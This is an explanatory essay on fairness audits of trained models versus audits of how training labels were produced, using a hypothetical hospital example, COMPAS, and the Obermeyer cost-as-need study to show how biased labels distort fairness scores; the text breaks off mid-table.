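# Fairness Audits of Finished Models and Audits of How Their Training Data Were Produced

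## From a recorded event to a fairness score

A machine-learning model is a program that learns from past examples, its training data, to make predictions about new cases. A fairness audit compares the model's predictions or errors across groups of people, such as how often it recommends men and women for a loan, or how often it misses illness in Black and white patients. A provenance audit instead examines how the training data were produced: who recorded the examples, what rules turned observations into categories, who decided the doubtful cases, and which records were discarded.

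An outsider can often do a fairness audit with little more than the model's outputs. A provenance audit depends on records that the developer, or the hospital or agency that supplied the data, may have kept badly or not at all. So it matters whether passing the fairness audit makes the provenance audit unnecessary. In *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness*, Black, Naidu and colleagues (2023) sorted the fairness literature by stage of development and found that most of it dealt with statistical modelling, with much less work on earlier decisions such as what the model should predict.

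A post-training fairness audit is a test of a model whose training has ended. But developers of language models use "post-training" for a stage of training itself, in which they adjust a model that has already learned from a large amount of text to follow instructions. A post-training fairness audit of a chatbot begins only after that stage.

### One patient's record

In a hypothetical example, a hospital network offers extra care, including home visits and regular calls from a nurse, to patients whose health would otherwise get worse. It has few places, so it trains a model on past patients to pick candidates. One of those past patients is a woman who came to an emergency department short of breath, with an infection starting in her blood. The true outcome, Y*, is 1 for a patient who needs extra care and 0 for one who does not. She needed it, so her Y* is 1, but no column in the hospital's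 database holds that value. The database will instead hold a recorded label, Y, as a stand-in for Y*.

First, an illness may go unobserved. A blood culture can reveal an infection, but only if a clinician orders one. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022) point out in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* that many medical datasets count untested patients as negative. If the test is accurate, the recorded label Y equals the true label Y* for everyone tested and 0 for everyone else. They use "disparate censorship" for any difference between groups in the rate of testing, and "undertesting" for a difference between patients at equal risk. Undertesting is more worrying, because a difference in overall rates might be reasonable if one group is healthier.

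Such differences exist, but the measured ones are small and do not all run in the same direction. In *Racial differences in laboratory testing as a potential mechanism for bias*, Chang, Nuppnau and colleagues (2024) matched Black and white emergency patients at two American teaching hospitals by age, sex, main complaint and urgency score. At the Boston hospital, 10.3% of the white patients and 9.5% of the Black patients had a blood culture, while 17.2% of the white patients and 19.3% of the Black patients had a troponin test, which checks for heart damage. The study could not establish why clinicians ordered the tests or which untested patients were ill, so it measures differences in testing that could bias labels but not the resulting bias.

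Suppose nobody ordered a culture for the breathless woman. Before she leaves, someone must choose a diagnostic code for her visit from a fixed list. This step, called coding, turns an observation into a category. "Shortness of breath" is on the list and is true, but it leaves out the infection. Tran, Tham and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Usability of Emergency Department Diagnostic Codes*, had two reviewers check 300 visits to the four public emergency departments in Tasmania. In the 208 visits that both reviewers rated the same way, 66.8% of the codes were correct. Only 4.3% were plainly wrong, but another 15.9% were so general that the reviewers considered them useless for research or audit.

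The network now wants a label for "needs extra care" and asks three clinicians to read each file. They will not always agree. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) used labels from 11 intensive-care consultants at one Glasgow hospital. The consultants, who were experienced and familiar with the task, had each graded the same 60 patient records on a five-point severity scale, using the same six measurements. Their agreement was 0.383 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

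Two of the three clinicians read the woman's file, find no infection in it and answer no. The third is uneasy about the breathlessness and answers yes. Aggregation, here by majority vote, turns the three answers into Y = 0, and the third clinician's doubt goes unrecorded unless somebody saves the individual answers. The data team then filters the files, dropping incomplete ones and perhaps also those on which the clinicians split. Tran and colleagues similarly excluded from their analysis the 92 visits on which their reviewers disagreed, so their 66.8% describes the cases that were easier to judge. In a training set, this filtering could remove more of one group than of another if one group's files are harder to read.

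Suppose her record stays in the training data, with its 0. The model learns from thousands of such records to produce a score, S, between 0 and 1, with higher scores meaning that Y = 1 is more likely. The network picks a threshold, and a patient whose score exceeds it gets the prediction Ŷ = 1 and an offer of extra care. Training fits the score to Y and makes no use of Y*.

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, define label bias as systematic rather than random error in the recorded outcome. When comparing groups, this error matters most if it differs by group. They prove that giving a model more information can improve its predictions of the recorded label while worsening its predictions of the true outcome. A developer who measures only error on the recorded label would mistake this change for an improvement.

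### Four measures from one table

The auditor handles the record last and adds one more variable, the group A, which is a protected characteristic such as race, sex or age. Here are invented results for 100 patients in each of two groups. The model gives only two scores, and the threshold lies between them.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8, offered extra care (Ŷ = 1) | 50 | 20 |
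| – of these, recorded as in need (Y = 1) | 40 | 16 |
| – of these, recorded as not in need (Y = 0) | 10 | 4 |
| Score 0.2, no offer (Ŷ = 0) | 50 | 80 |
| – of these, recorded as in need (Y = 1) | 10 | 16 |
| – of these, recorded as not in need (Y = 0) | 40 | 64 |

The *demographic parity gap* is the difference between the groups in the share of people who receive a positive prediction:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)| = |0.50 − 0.20| = 0.30.

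It needs no labels. Some auditors divide the two shares instead, which gives 0.4 here, and compare the result with the American "four-fifths rule", a traditional threshold of 0.8 in employment law. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) raise two objections to demographic parity as a standard. A lender could satisfy it by accepting qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages matched. And if the outcome is more common in one group, even a perfect predictor fails the standard.

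Their alternative starts from errors. The *true positive rate* is the share of people with Y = 1 whom the model selects: 40 of 50 in group 0, or 80%, and 16 of 32 in group 1, or 50%. The *false positive rate* is the share of people with Y = 0 whom the model selects: 10 of 50, or 20%, against 4 of 68, or about 6%. *Equalized odds* requires both rates to be equal across groups:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1.

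A weaker version, *equal opportunity*, requires only equal true positive rates. The hospital's model fails both.

*Calibration across groups* instead tests whether people with the same score have the same average outcome in each group. At a score of 0.8, 40 of 50 people in group 0 and 16 of 20 in group 1 have a recorded need, which is 80% in both cases. At 0.2, the counts are 10 of 50 and 16 of 80, both 20%, so the model is perfectly calibrated across groups.

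So the same model, on the same patients, passes one respected test and fails the others, and better engineering would not remove the conflict. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) explains that when the outcome is more common in one group than in the other, no predictor can satisfy both equalized odds and calibration, except in very restricted cases. Kleinberg and colleagues and Chouldechova proved this independently. In the table, the conflict arises because Group 1 has fewer high scores, so the model misses a larger share of its patients in recorded need: 16 of 32 have low scores, against 10 of 50 in the other group.

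The table records 50 patients in need in group 0 and 32 in group 1. That difference may come from the patients' health. It may also come from missed tests and vague codes like the breathless woman's, in which case some of the 68 people in group 1 with Y = 0 have Y* = 1. The table would look the same either way. Hardt and colleagues define Y as the "true outcome", which is fairly reasonable for their example of loan default, since a lender knows who stopped paying. It is less reasonable for need for care, which can go unrecorded. Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues (2021), who worked on Facebook's own systems, note in *Fairness On The Ground* that equalized odds and calibration both assume that the measured labels are the truth. They therefore examined the errors of the people who labelled content separately from the errors of the models.

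### What each auditor needs

To fill in the table, a fairness auditor needs the model's predictions or scores, each person's group and, for everything except demographic parity, a reference label to check the predictions against. The auditor does not need to know how the model works. Hardt and colleagues call such tests *oblivious* because they use only the joint distribution of label, group and prediction or score.

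Access to a model's internals adds little to an estimate of its demographic parity gap. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and had a second network estimate each one's gap. They varied the number of queries, the size of the estimating network and the depth of access, from predictions alone to the classifier's internal layers. More queries and a larger network improved the estimates more than deeper access did. The classifiers had only five inputs each, so the finding may not carry over in detail to large systems, but it is consistent with the gap being a property of a model's outputs.

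A provenance auditor needs a different set of documents. For the breathless woman these would be:

- the coding rules, including what happens to untested patients
- the instructions that the three clinicians received
- their separate answers, before the vote
- the logs of what the data team removed or changed, and when.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that even "white-box" access, which lets an auditor inspect a model's code and internal numbers, typically leaves out the training data. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024) classify access to data, documentation and development methods separately, as "outside-the-box" access. For health research, Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, provide questions for reviewers to ask about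 a study, including whether a negative label could mean that no test was done rather than that no disease was present, and whether anyone can still reconstruct the exclusions and transformations.

Often nobody can trace a label to the person who assigned it. In *Embedding Provenance in Computer Vision Datasets with JSON-LD*, Vonderhaar, Procko and Elvira (2026) propose that developers record the person and date for each act of labelling, cleaning and exclusion, using one of several existing formats designed for this. In the Tasmanian hospitals, any clinician can assign a diagnostic code to any patient, including patients they never treated. The hospitals' system does not store who assigned each code, so no later audit can recover that information.

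The reference labels connect the two audits. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes how developers usually collect one dataset and then split it into training and test portions. The test patients came from the same emergency departments as the training patients, and their labels came from the same code list and majority vote. If the breathless woman is in the test portion and the model gives her a low score, the auditor counts the prediction as correct.

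### Detect, explain, certify

Whether a fairness audit can substitute for a provenance audit depends on whether the purpose is to detect a disparity, explain its cause, or certify that there is none.

Output tests are best at detection. They yield evidence about the system in use, and an auditor can repeat them whenever the developer changes the model. The main obstacle is having too few people in a group. In the table, group 1's true positive rate of 50% is based on only 32 patients, so its standard 95% margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way. Ferrara shows that for small groups, such as older women of one ethnicity, there can be too little data to reveal a disparity of a given size even if it exists. Output tests also detect only disparities in Ŷ or in errors measured against Y. If need goes unrecorded more often in one group, the disparity in errors against Y* can be larger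 or smaller than the measured one.

Explaining a disparity is harder than measuring it. Suresh and Guttag imagine two engineers. One has a smile detector that misses more smiles on women's faces, and she fixes it by collecting more pictures of women. The other has a model that rates women as less suitable for a job. Collecting more records of women changes nothing, because the human ratings in the records were skewed. The two models' scores look alike, but the problems need different remedies. Hardt and colleagues prove that some different causal histories cannot be told apart by any oblivious test, meaning one that uses only the predictions, the outcomes and the protected attribute.

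People also struggle to reason backwards from a harm to its cause. Black and colleagues gave 37 graduate students, all with some training in machine learning, a lecture on how each stage of development can cause harm, then asked them to propose causes for a harm in a field of their choice. One team claimed that child-welfare scoring software harmed Black families because it had only three racial categories, but gave no plausible mechanism connecting the two. Professionals with access to the data should do better than students in a half-hour classroom exercise, though one professional investigation had only moderate success. Under a 2020 agreement with the lender Upstart and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, the law firm Relman Colfax found a racial difference in the approval rates of Upstart's model. To find a fairer version, the investigators built and tested models with many combinations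 of input variables. They found one that was less discriminatory and somewhat less accurate than the original, but by then Upstart had replaced the model under investigation.

Certification is the most demanding use of an audit. Failing to find a gap is weak evidence when the sample is small, so a careful auditor fixes a tolerance in advance. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas and Sourla, 2026) treats the audit as a test that continues until the accumulated answers support either compliance or violation within that tolerance. This method accounts properly for chance, but it does not correct errors in the labels. More data will not correct them either, because a million patients with the same recording error give a very precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

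The best-known example comes from this kind of programme. Obermeyer and colleagues studied models that used patients' future costs as the measure of their need for care. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* reports that the models predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients, yet the results were still biased against Black patients. An auditor who compared predictive accuracy by race, with cost as the reference label, could have certified the models in good faith. Extending that certificate from Y to Y* requires evidence that the label represents need equally well in both groups. This evidence must come from outside the table, either from the history of the labels or from a separate measurement of need.

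## What a fairness score shows when the labels are biased

Suppose the hospital network's patients fall into two groups of 1,000 people, and 400 people in each group truly need extra care. The hospital records need correctly in group 1. In group 2, missed tests and vague codes like the breathless woman's leave half the need unrecorded, so 200 of the 400 have the label Y = 0. The model then flags people for extra care as follows:

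| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as in need (Y = 1) | 400 | 200 |
| – of these, flagged (Ŷ = 1) | 320 | 160 |
| Recorded as not in need (Y = 0) | 600 | 800 |
| – of these, flagged (Ŷ = 1) | 60 | 80 |
| True positive rate on recorded labels | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| False positive rate on recorded labels | 0.10 | 0.10 |

On these labels, equalized odds holds exactly. But 200 of group 2's 800 recorded negatives are people in need, and the model flagged only 80 of the 800, so it found at most 80 of those 200 people and perhaps none. Among the people actually in need in group 2, its true positive rate is between 160/400 = 0.40 and 240/400 = 0.60, compared with 0.80 in group 1. The model misses 80 people in need in group 1 and between 160 and 240 in group 2.

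The model flags 38% of group 1 and 24% of group 2. An auditor would notice this gap, but the difference in recorded need would seem to justify all of it. Recorded need is 40% in group 1 and 20% in group 2, so any model that flags 80% of recorded positives and 10% of recorded negatives in each group will produce these selection rates.

Some other statistics are misleading. Among people the model flags, 84% in group 1 and only 67% in group 2 have a recorded need, so the model appears to flag people in group 2 too readily. Among people it does not flag, 13% in group 1 and 5% in group 2 have a recorded need, which gives the same impression. But the share of unflagged people in group 2 who actually have a need is between 21% and 32%. A developer who tried to equalize the recorded figures would raise the threshold for group 2 and miss even more of its patients who have a need.

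Researchers can reproduce this effect by deliberately corrupting labels and keeping the originals for comparison. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) reports such a test on models that outline a region of an image, scored by how much the model's outline overlaps the labelled one. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, raising the level of corruption from 50% to 75% shrank the gap between groups from 11.4% to 10.0% when measured against the corrupted labels. Measured against the clean labels, the gap grew from 5.5% to 17.0%. The paper calls this a "biased ruler effect".

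Biased labels can also make a fair classifier look unfair. Anchlia and Choi (2023), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Fairness under Label Bias*, construct a dataset of 200 people on which a simple classifier correctly identifies 75% of those in each group whose true label is positive. Measured against the biased labels, its true positive rates are 64% and 50%, so an auditor would fail it.

Both tests depended on clean labels, which an ordinary auditor does not have. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) also relied on them in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. They took seven datasets common in fairness research, changed positive labels to negative for some members of the disadvantaged group in the training data, and left the test labels alone. In other runs they removed some or all members of that group from the training data. Removing people harmed fairness less than is usually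 supposed. Biased labels did much more harm, especially when other features let the model infer group membership.

### Two causal stories with the same statistics

Hardt and colleagues show that even when every recorded outcome is true, an oblivious test cannot distinguish between two situations they describe. In both, a lender wants to predict whether applicants will repay, and repayment is more common in one group.

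In Scenario I, the lender has two pieces of information about each applicant. One is a fact, such as the languages spoken at home or a great-great-grandfather's profession, that reveals the applicant's group and is related to repayment only through that group. The other is the applicant's financial activity, which is related to the group only through repayment. The most accurate score adds the two, so applicants with identical financial records can receive different scores because of their ancestry, which looks like profiling. A lender who wanted to satisfy equalized odds would drop the ancestral fact and use only financial activity.

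Scenario II has only one piece of information, the applicant's wealth. One group is richer than the other, and the chance of repayment depends only on wealth. The most accurate score is wealth itself, so equally rich applicants get equal scores whatever their group. Many people would find this less objectionable, but it violates equalized odds. To satisfy that criterion, the lender would have to adjust each score according to the applicant's group.

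Proposition 6.1 establishes that these two situations can produce identical statistics. In the construction, half the applicants belong to each group, and both group (A) and repayment are coded +1 or −1. In Scenario I, 88% of one group repay and 12% of the other. Financial activity equals the repayment code plus random noise from a standard bell curve, and the best score is financial activity plus A. In Scenario II, Hardt and colleagues give wealth the same distribution that the best score had in Scenario I, which is a mixture of two bell curves within each group. The probability of repayment is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)) at wealth x, the same function that related repayment to the score in Scenario I.

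The outcome, the group, the most accurate score and the best score under equalized odds have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. In both, the most accurate score is calibrated across groups but fails equalized odds. So if profiling by ancestry and lending by wealth deserve different verdicts, every oblivious test gives the wrong verdict on at least one of them.

An auditor might also ask for the input features, but the extra columns help little on their own. Suppose the auditor receives the ancestral fact X₁, financial activity X₂ and wealth X₃. In the constructed example, X₃ = X₁ + X₂, which is consistent with two explanations. Wealth may drive repayment, or the column called X₃ may be only a total of the other two. To decide, the auditor must know what the columns mean and which of them influence which. Some of this is general knowledge, such as the fact that a great-great-grandfather's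 job cannot depend on a loan, and some is in the records of how the lender obtained each column.

Causal assumptions can help an auditor assess fairness even when they are incomplete. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) presents a method for cases in which the auditor does not fully know the causal model. Counterfactual measures describe whether a decision would have changed had the person belonged to another group. The method returns a range of values for such a measure that is consistent with the data and the assumptions. The width of the range depends on how much the auditor knows in advance.

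Hardt and colleagues write that satisfying their fairness criterion is not conclusive "proof of fairness" and that violating it does not prove unfairness. They recommend using it to find concerns that people who know the field should investigate, and they warn that the measurement of the outcome may itself be biased.

### How much bias would overturn the verdict

The best defence of the output audit is that the auditor can calculate how wrong the labels would have to be for the verdict to change, instead of assuming that they are right. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) developed this kind of sensitivity analysis for tools meant to predict whether someone will reoffend. Developers train and test these tools on whether the police arrest the person again, which is not the same as whether the person reoffends.

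Their method starts with the four cells of the recorded table. Within one group, let p₁₁ be the share of people with Y = 1 whom the model flags and p₁₀ the share with Y = 1 whom it does not. Let p₀₁ and p₀₀ be the corresponding shares for Y = 0. The hidden-positive rate α is the share of the group with Y* = 1 but Y = 0, and α₁ is the part of α that the model flags. If there are no errors in the other direction, meaning no false arrests, then the true rates are

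TPR* = (p₁₁ + α₁) / (p₁₁ + p₁₀ + α)

FPR* = (p₀₁ − α₁) / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α).

The auditor knows neither α nor α₁. But for any given α, the extreme cases are that the model flags all the hidden positives or none of them, which gives

p₁₁ / (p₁₁ + p₁₀ + α) ≤ TPR* ≤ (p₁₁ + α) / (p₁₁ + p₁₀ + α)

(p₀₁ − α) / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α) ≤ FPR* ≤ p₀₁ / (p₀₀ + p₀₁ − α).

The share of flagged people who are truly positive lies between its recorded value and (p₁₁ + α) / (p₁₁ + p₀₁). These formulas hold as long as α is no larger than either p₀₁ or p₀₀. In the hospital example, α is 0.20 and p₀₁ is 0.08, so the model cannot have flagged all the hidden cases. Replacing α with 0.08 in the numerator of the upper limit gives (0.16 + 0.08) / 0.40 = 0.60, as before.

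An auditor of the hospital's model could use these formulas without knowing that 200 cases are hidden. Suppose the auditor tolerates a difference of 0.05 between the groups' true positive rates and takes group 1's rate of 0.80 as correct. For group 2, the possibilities are:

| Hidden cases in group 2 | α | Lowest possible TPR* | Highest possible TPR* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 14 | 0.014 | 0.748 | 0.813 |
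| 50 | 0.050 | 0.640 | 0.840 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.533 | 0.800 |
| 121 | 0.121 | 0.498 | 0.748 |
| 200 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.600 |

If there are 13 or fewer hidden cases, the model stays within the tolerance no matter which people they are. With 14 to 120 it may fail, and with 121 or more it must fail. Reporting these thresholds is much more informative than reporting only that the model passed, and the auditor can calculate them from the recorded table alone.

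Fogliato and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to assess defendants. In 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated them as low risk less often. Its defenders answered that it was calibrated across races. They and others attributed the unequal error rates to the higher recorded rate of reoffending among Black defendants, which puts calibration and equal error rates in conflict.

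If that explanation were complete, the disparities might vanish in a population where both groups reoffended equally often. Fogliato and colleagues test this by setting α at 0.12 for white defendants, the value at which white defendants' true reoffending rate would equal the recorded rate for Black defendants. For simplicity, they treat the records of Black defendants as complete, so α represents the additional hidden reoffending among white defendants. For most ways of dividing the hidden reoffenders between high and low risk, the disparities were larger than in ProPublica's data.

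COMPAS rated as high risk 52% of the white defendants whom the police rearrested and 23% of those whom they did not. Both rates were higher for Black defendants. Counting the white defendants who reoffended but were not rearrested would narrow the gap in true positive rates only if the tool had flagged more than 52% of them, and the gap in false positive rates only if it had flagged fewer than 23%. Both cannot be true, so at least one true gap must be wider than the recorded one. This conclusion holds for any value of α, but it depends on the assumptions about false arrests and complete records.

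Other conclusions about COMPAS were fragile. Its ability to rank reoffenders above non-reoffenders, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, was about 0.69 for both races. For white defendants, that figure could range from 0.63 to 0.76 with α = 0.05, and from 0.51 to 0.84 with α = 0.12. Calibration, the main argument of the tool's defenders, could fail for some arrangements of the hidden cases at α = 0.04 and might fail for all of them at α = 0.07. In a second test of calibration, 20 hidden reoffenders were enough to make it fail if all had a risk score of 8 out of 10.

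Small errors in the labels can also overturn a finding of unfairness. Fogliato and colleagues built a risk score from Pennsylvania sentencing records, and it appeared, with overwhelming statistical evidence, to overestimate the risk of white offenders. Yet 1,001 white offenders whose reoffending went unrecorded, or 6.9% of all white offenders who truly reoffended, would be enough to make the score calibrated. A court that lowered white offenders' scores to correct the apparent bias might be building a difference in policing into its decisions.

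These limits describe the worst cases. When Fogliato and colleagues simulated plausible ways in which people escape arrest, the reoffenders who were not arrested were spread across high and low scores, and the limits were too pessimistic. But they could not rule out the worst cases from the recorded data alone.

### Where a credible α comes from

A threshold such as "14 hidden cases" is useful only to a reader who can judge whether 14 is a lot. The value of 0.12 in the COMPAS reanalysis does not help with that, because it comes from assuming that both races reoffend equally often, not from measuring how many offences went unrecorded.

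Fogliato and colleagues also tried to estimate the error from the COMPAS data alone, using two standard estimators and four types of model. They estimated the share of reoffenders whose new offenses go unrecorded, which is a different quantity from α. (In the hospital example this share is 0.5, while α is 0.2.) Both estimators assume that recording errors are equally likely for all reoffenders of the same race. One also assumes that a defendant's features fully determine whether he or she reoffends, and it gave 0.54 to 0.55 for white defendants. The other adds only the assumption that some kinds of defendant are certain to reoffend, and it gave 0.12 to 0.18. The estimate therefore depends heavily on an assumption that nobody can check in those data. Fogliato and colleagues think the assumptions are unlikely to hold.

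Assumptions about label errors can also make a fairness score look more reliable than it is. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) recomputed the COMPAS bounds with software that accepts different assumptions about how errors arise. They reproduced the original bounds, then assumed that, among true reoffenders of the same race, the chance of going unrecorded does not depend on the features the model uses. Under this assumption, the model flags hidden and recorded reoffenders at the same rate, so the true positive rate calculated from the records is correct however many offences are missing. Fawkes and colleagues warn that an unrealistic assumption of this sort gives a false sense of security. They advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible and check which added ones affect the result.

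In policing, evidence about how arrests happen makes the assumption doubtful. Fogliato and colleagues cite surveys in which white Americans were at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans were more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. The limited evidence on violent crime suggests that unequal enforcement plays little part in those arrests. A credible α is therefore much larger for a dataset full of drug arrests than for one about assaults, so an auditor has to find out which offences count as reoffending in the data.

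The hospital auditor is in a similar position. The testing rates that Chang and colleagues measured in Boston are a start, but a sample of untested patients who were later examined would be better. Outside data would also be better if the people whose outcomes became known were selected at random rather than by a clinician or an employer, as in some randomized hiring data. A single α works better for missed cases than for a label that measures something else, such as health costs in the models that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

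An auditor who has done a sensitivity analysis still needs a provenance audit, but no longer has to reconstruct the history of every label. It may be enough to show, from the recording process or a separate measurement, that fewer than 14 people in 1,000 could have gone unrecorded, or that more than 120 in 1,000 must have.

### Criteria that withstand labelling errors

Some fairness criteria are more robust to biased labels than others. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2023) analysed a firm that uses biased data to choose a threshold for each of two groups, subject to a fairness criterion, and then applies those thresholds to people whose true qualifications are known. They proved which criteria would still hold on the true labels.

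| Error in the data | Equal selection rates | Equal true positive rates | Equal false positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some qualified members of the disadvantaged group recorded as unqualified, at random | Hold | Hold | Break |
| Some unqualified members of the advantaged group recorded as qualified, at random | Hold | Break in general | Hold |
| Scores of qualified members of the disadvantaged group recorded as too low | Break | Break | Hold |

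If a firm overlooks qualified people at random, the people it records as qualified are still a representative sample of all qualified people, so the true positive rate measured on them is correct. But the people it records as unqualified include the qualified people it overlooked, which distorts the false positive rate. Label errors that distort either rate generally distort measurements of equalized odds too.

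In experiments on credit scores, the violation of equal false positive rates grew from less than 0.01 to about 0.04 as the labels worsened, while the other two criteria in the table were still met. Even so, the thresholds rose for both groups, and the firm turned away more qualified people. Results on two other datasets, one on income and one on credit, mostly agreed with the theory. In one case, true positive rates stayed equal despite a label error that the theory predicted would make them unequal, because the dataset contained few people whose labels could change.

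The theorem about equal true positive rates does not apply to the hospital. The hospital's errors are also people in need whom nobody recorded, but the theorem covers only random omissions, and these are not random. If they were, the model would flag hidden patients at the same rate as recorded ones, 80%, and so would flag 160 of the 200. But it flags only 80 recorded negatives in total. The hidden patients must therefore differ from the recorded ones in ways that lower their scores, as one would expect if clinicians skip tests for patients who do not look ill and the model relies on the same signs.

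Fawkes and colleagues compared the criteria without assuming that errors are random. They trained three kinds of classifier on 14 datasets common in fairness research and calculated how large each disparity could be for a given amount of error. They also checked the datasets for three problems: outcomes that stand in for something else, missing people, and decisions by the firm that affect the outcome. Every dataset had at least one of these problems, and about 60% had all three. Demographic parity was the most robust criterion, while criteria based on the share of flagged people who are truly positive were the most fragile. In one income dataset, with errors in 5% of labels and 5% of people missing, the true disparity of a classifier trained for equalized odds could be as large as the measure allows.

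Demographic parity is robust to label bias because it uses no outcome labels. In the hospital example, it correctly flags a gap of 14 percentage points between groups with equal need. But it would flag the same gap if group 2 really were healthier, and an auditor cannot tell from the biased labels which is the case.

### Correction by reweighting

A developer might try to correct for label bias using only the dataset. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, propose reweighting the training records without changing their labels. If the model makes too few positive predictions for a group, the method increases the weight of that group's positive records, reduces the weight of its negative ones, retrains the model, and repeats. They prove that, with the right weights, training on the biased labels is equivalent to training on the true ones, apart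 from a change in how much each kind of person counts.

The proof assumes that the true labels satisfy the developer's chosen fairness criterion and that the biased labels are as close to the true ones as their degree of bias allows. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions. Jiang and Nachum have in mind a person who tries to label accurately but is prejudiced.

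If the criterion is demographic parity, the first part means that the true outcome is equally common in all groups. The second part then implies that bias changes the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group. For the hospital's group 2, the developer would give each recorded positive the weight of 2⅔ recorded negatives, which raises recorded need to 40% of the total weight. This raises scores across the group, but most of the benefit goes to people who resemble the patients already on record. The breathless woman's odds did not shrink by a factor shared across the group. Without a blood culture, she had almost no chance of a positive label for her infection, and the patients most like her in the data were also untested and labeled zero.

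Jiang and Nachum's experiments show that reweighting can work well but needs outside knowledge. On a dataset of handwritten digits, they changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". On correctly labelled test images, an ordinary model trained on these altered labels was 88.2% accurate, the reweighted model 96.2%, and a model trained on the true labels 97.9%. But Jiang and Nachum had set the method to predict "2" for 10% of images because they knew this was the true rate. On the income dataset, where nobody knew the true labels, reweighting cut the violation of demographic parity from 0.117 to 0.004 and raised the error rate from 14.2% to 16.5%. Because that error is measured against the recorded labels, the increase could mean either that the model became less accurate or that the labels were wrong.

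An audit on biased labels can also make a repaired model look fairer than it is. When Anchlia and Choi tested reweighting on synthetic data with known true labels, the real difference in true positive rates fell to 0.052, compared with 0.494 for an ordinary model. The reweighted model's difference was only 0.020 when measured on the biased labels. Their own method infers a probable true label for each person, and auditing against those labels raised the estimate to 0.047. The method assumes that the true label is independent of the group. This happens to be correct for the hospital's two groups, which each have 400 people in need, but if group 2 had only 200, the method would overestimate that group's need.

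## Choosing and coding the outcome

Reweighting and sensitivity analysis both start from a label that is already defined. To define it, a developer has to choose something measurable to stand in for the true outcome, accept that some people will have no measurement, and decide where on a scale "no" becomes "yes". These choices can produce a label that favours one group even when clerks follow the rules without mistakes.

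*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives an example from hiring. A company might define good employees as people who are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, this definition puts them at a disadvantage, even if they do other parts of the job better and the company records lateness accurately.

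### Health costs as a stand-in for need

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a real counterpart to the hypothetical hospital network's model in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). American health systems used this commercial model to choose patients for extra care. By industry estimates, health systems and insurers apply such models to about 200 million people a year.

The researchers obtained the model's scores for primary care patients at one large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. All the patients had insurance, and 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if they scored at or above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th. The model used one year of insurance claims, without race, to predict a patient's total medical costs in the next year.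 So the recorded label Y was cost, while the true outcome Y* was need for care.

Measured against cost, the model was roughly calibrated across races. Measured against illness, it was not:

| Patients with similar scores | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average yearly cost at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average yearly cost in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

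At the threshold score for automatic selection, Black patients had 26.3% more diagnosed chronic illnesses than white patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol.

The cause was lower spending on Black patients. They cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, or $1,144 less when the specific illnesses were also the same. They had less surgery and specialist care but more emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues list possible reasons, including transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients, but could not separate them with their data. Whatever the reason, a model that predicts these costs accurately will underestimate Black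 patients' needs, so improving its accuracy will not correct the underestimate.

To estimate how many patients this affected, the researchers simulated a correction. They repeatedly replaced a white patient above the threshold with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. The Black share of the automatically selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used illnesses from the year the model was meant to predict, so 46.5% measures the disparity and is not a forecast of what a better model would achieve.

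A second experiment better shows what a developer could achieve. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models that differed only in their label, and tested them on patients held out of training. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The first three columns of figures give the share of each total that belongs to the 3% of patients with the highest scores.

| Training label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of the top group |
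|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
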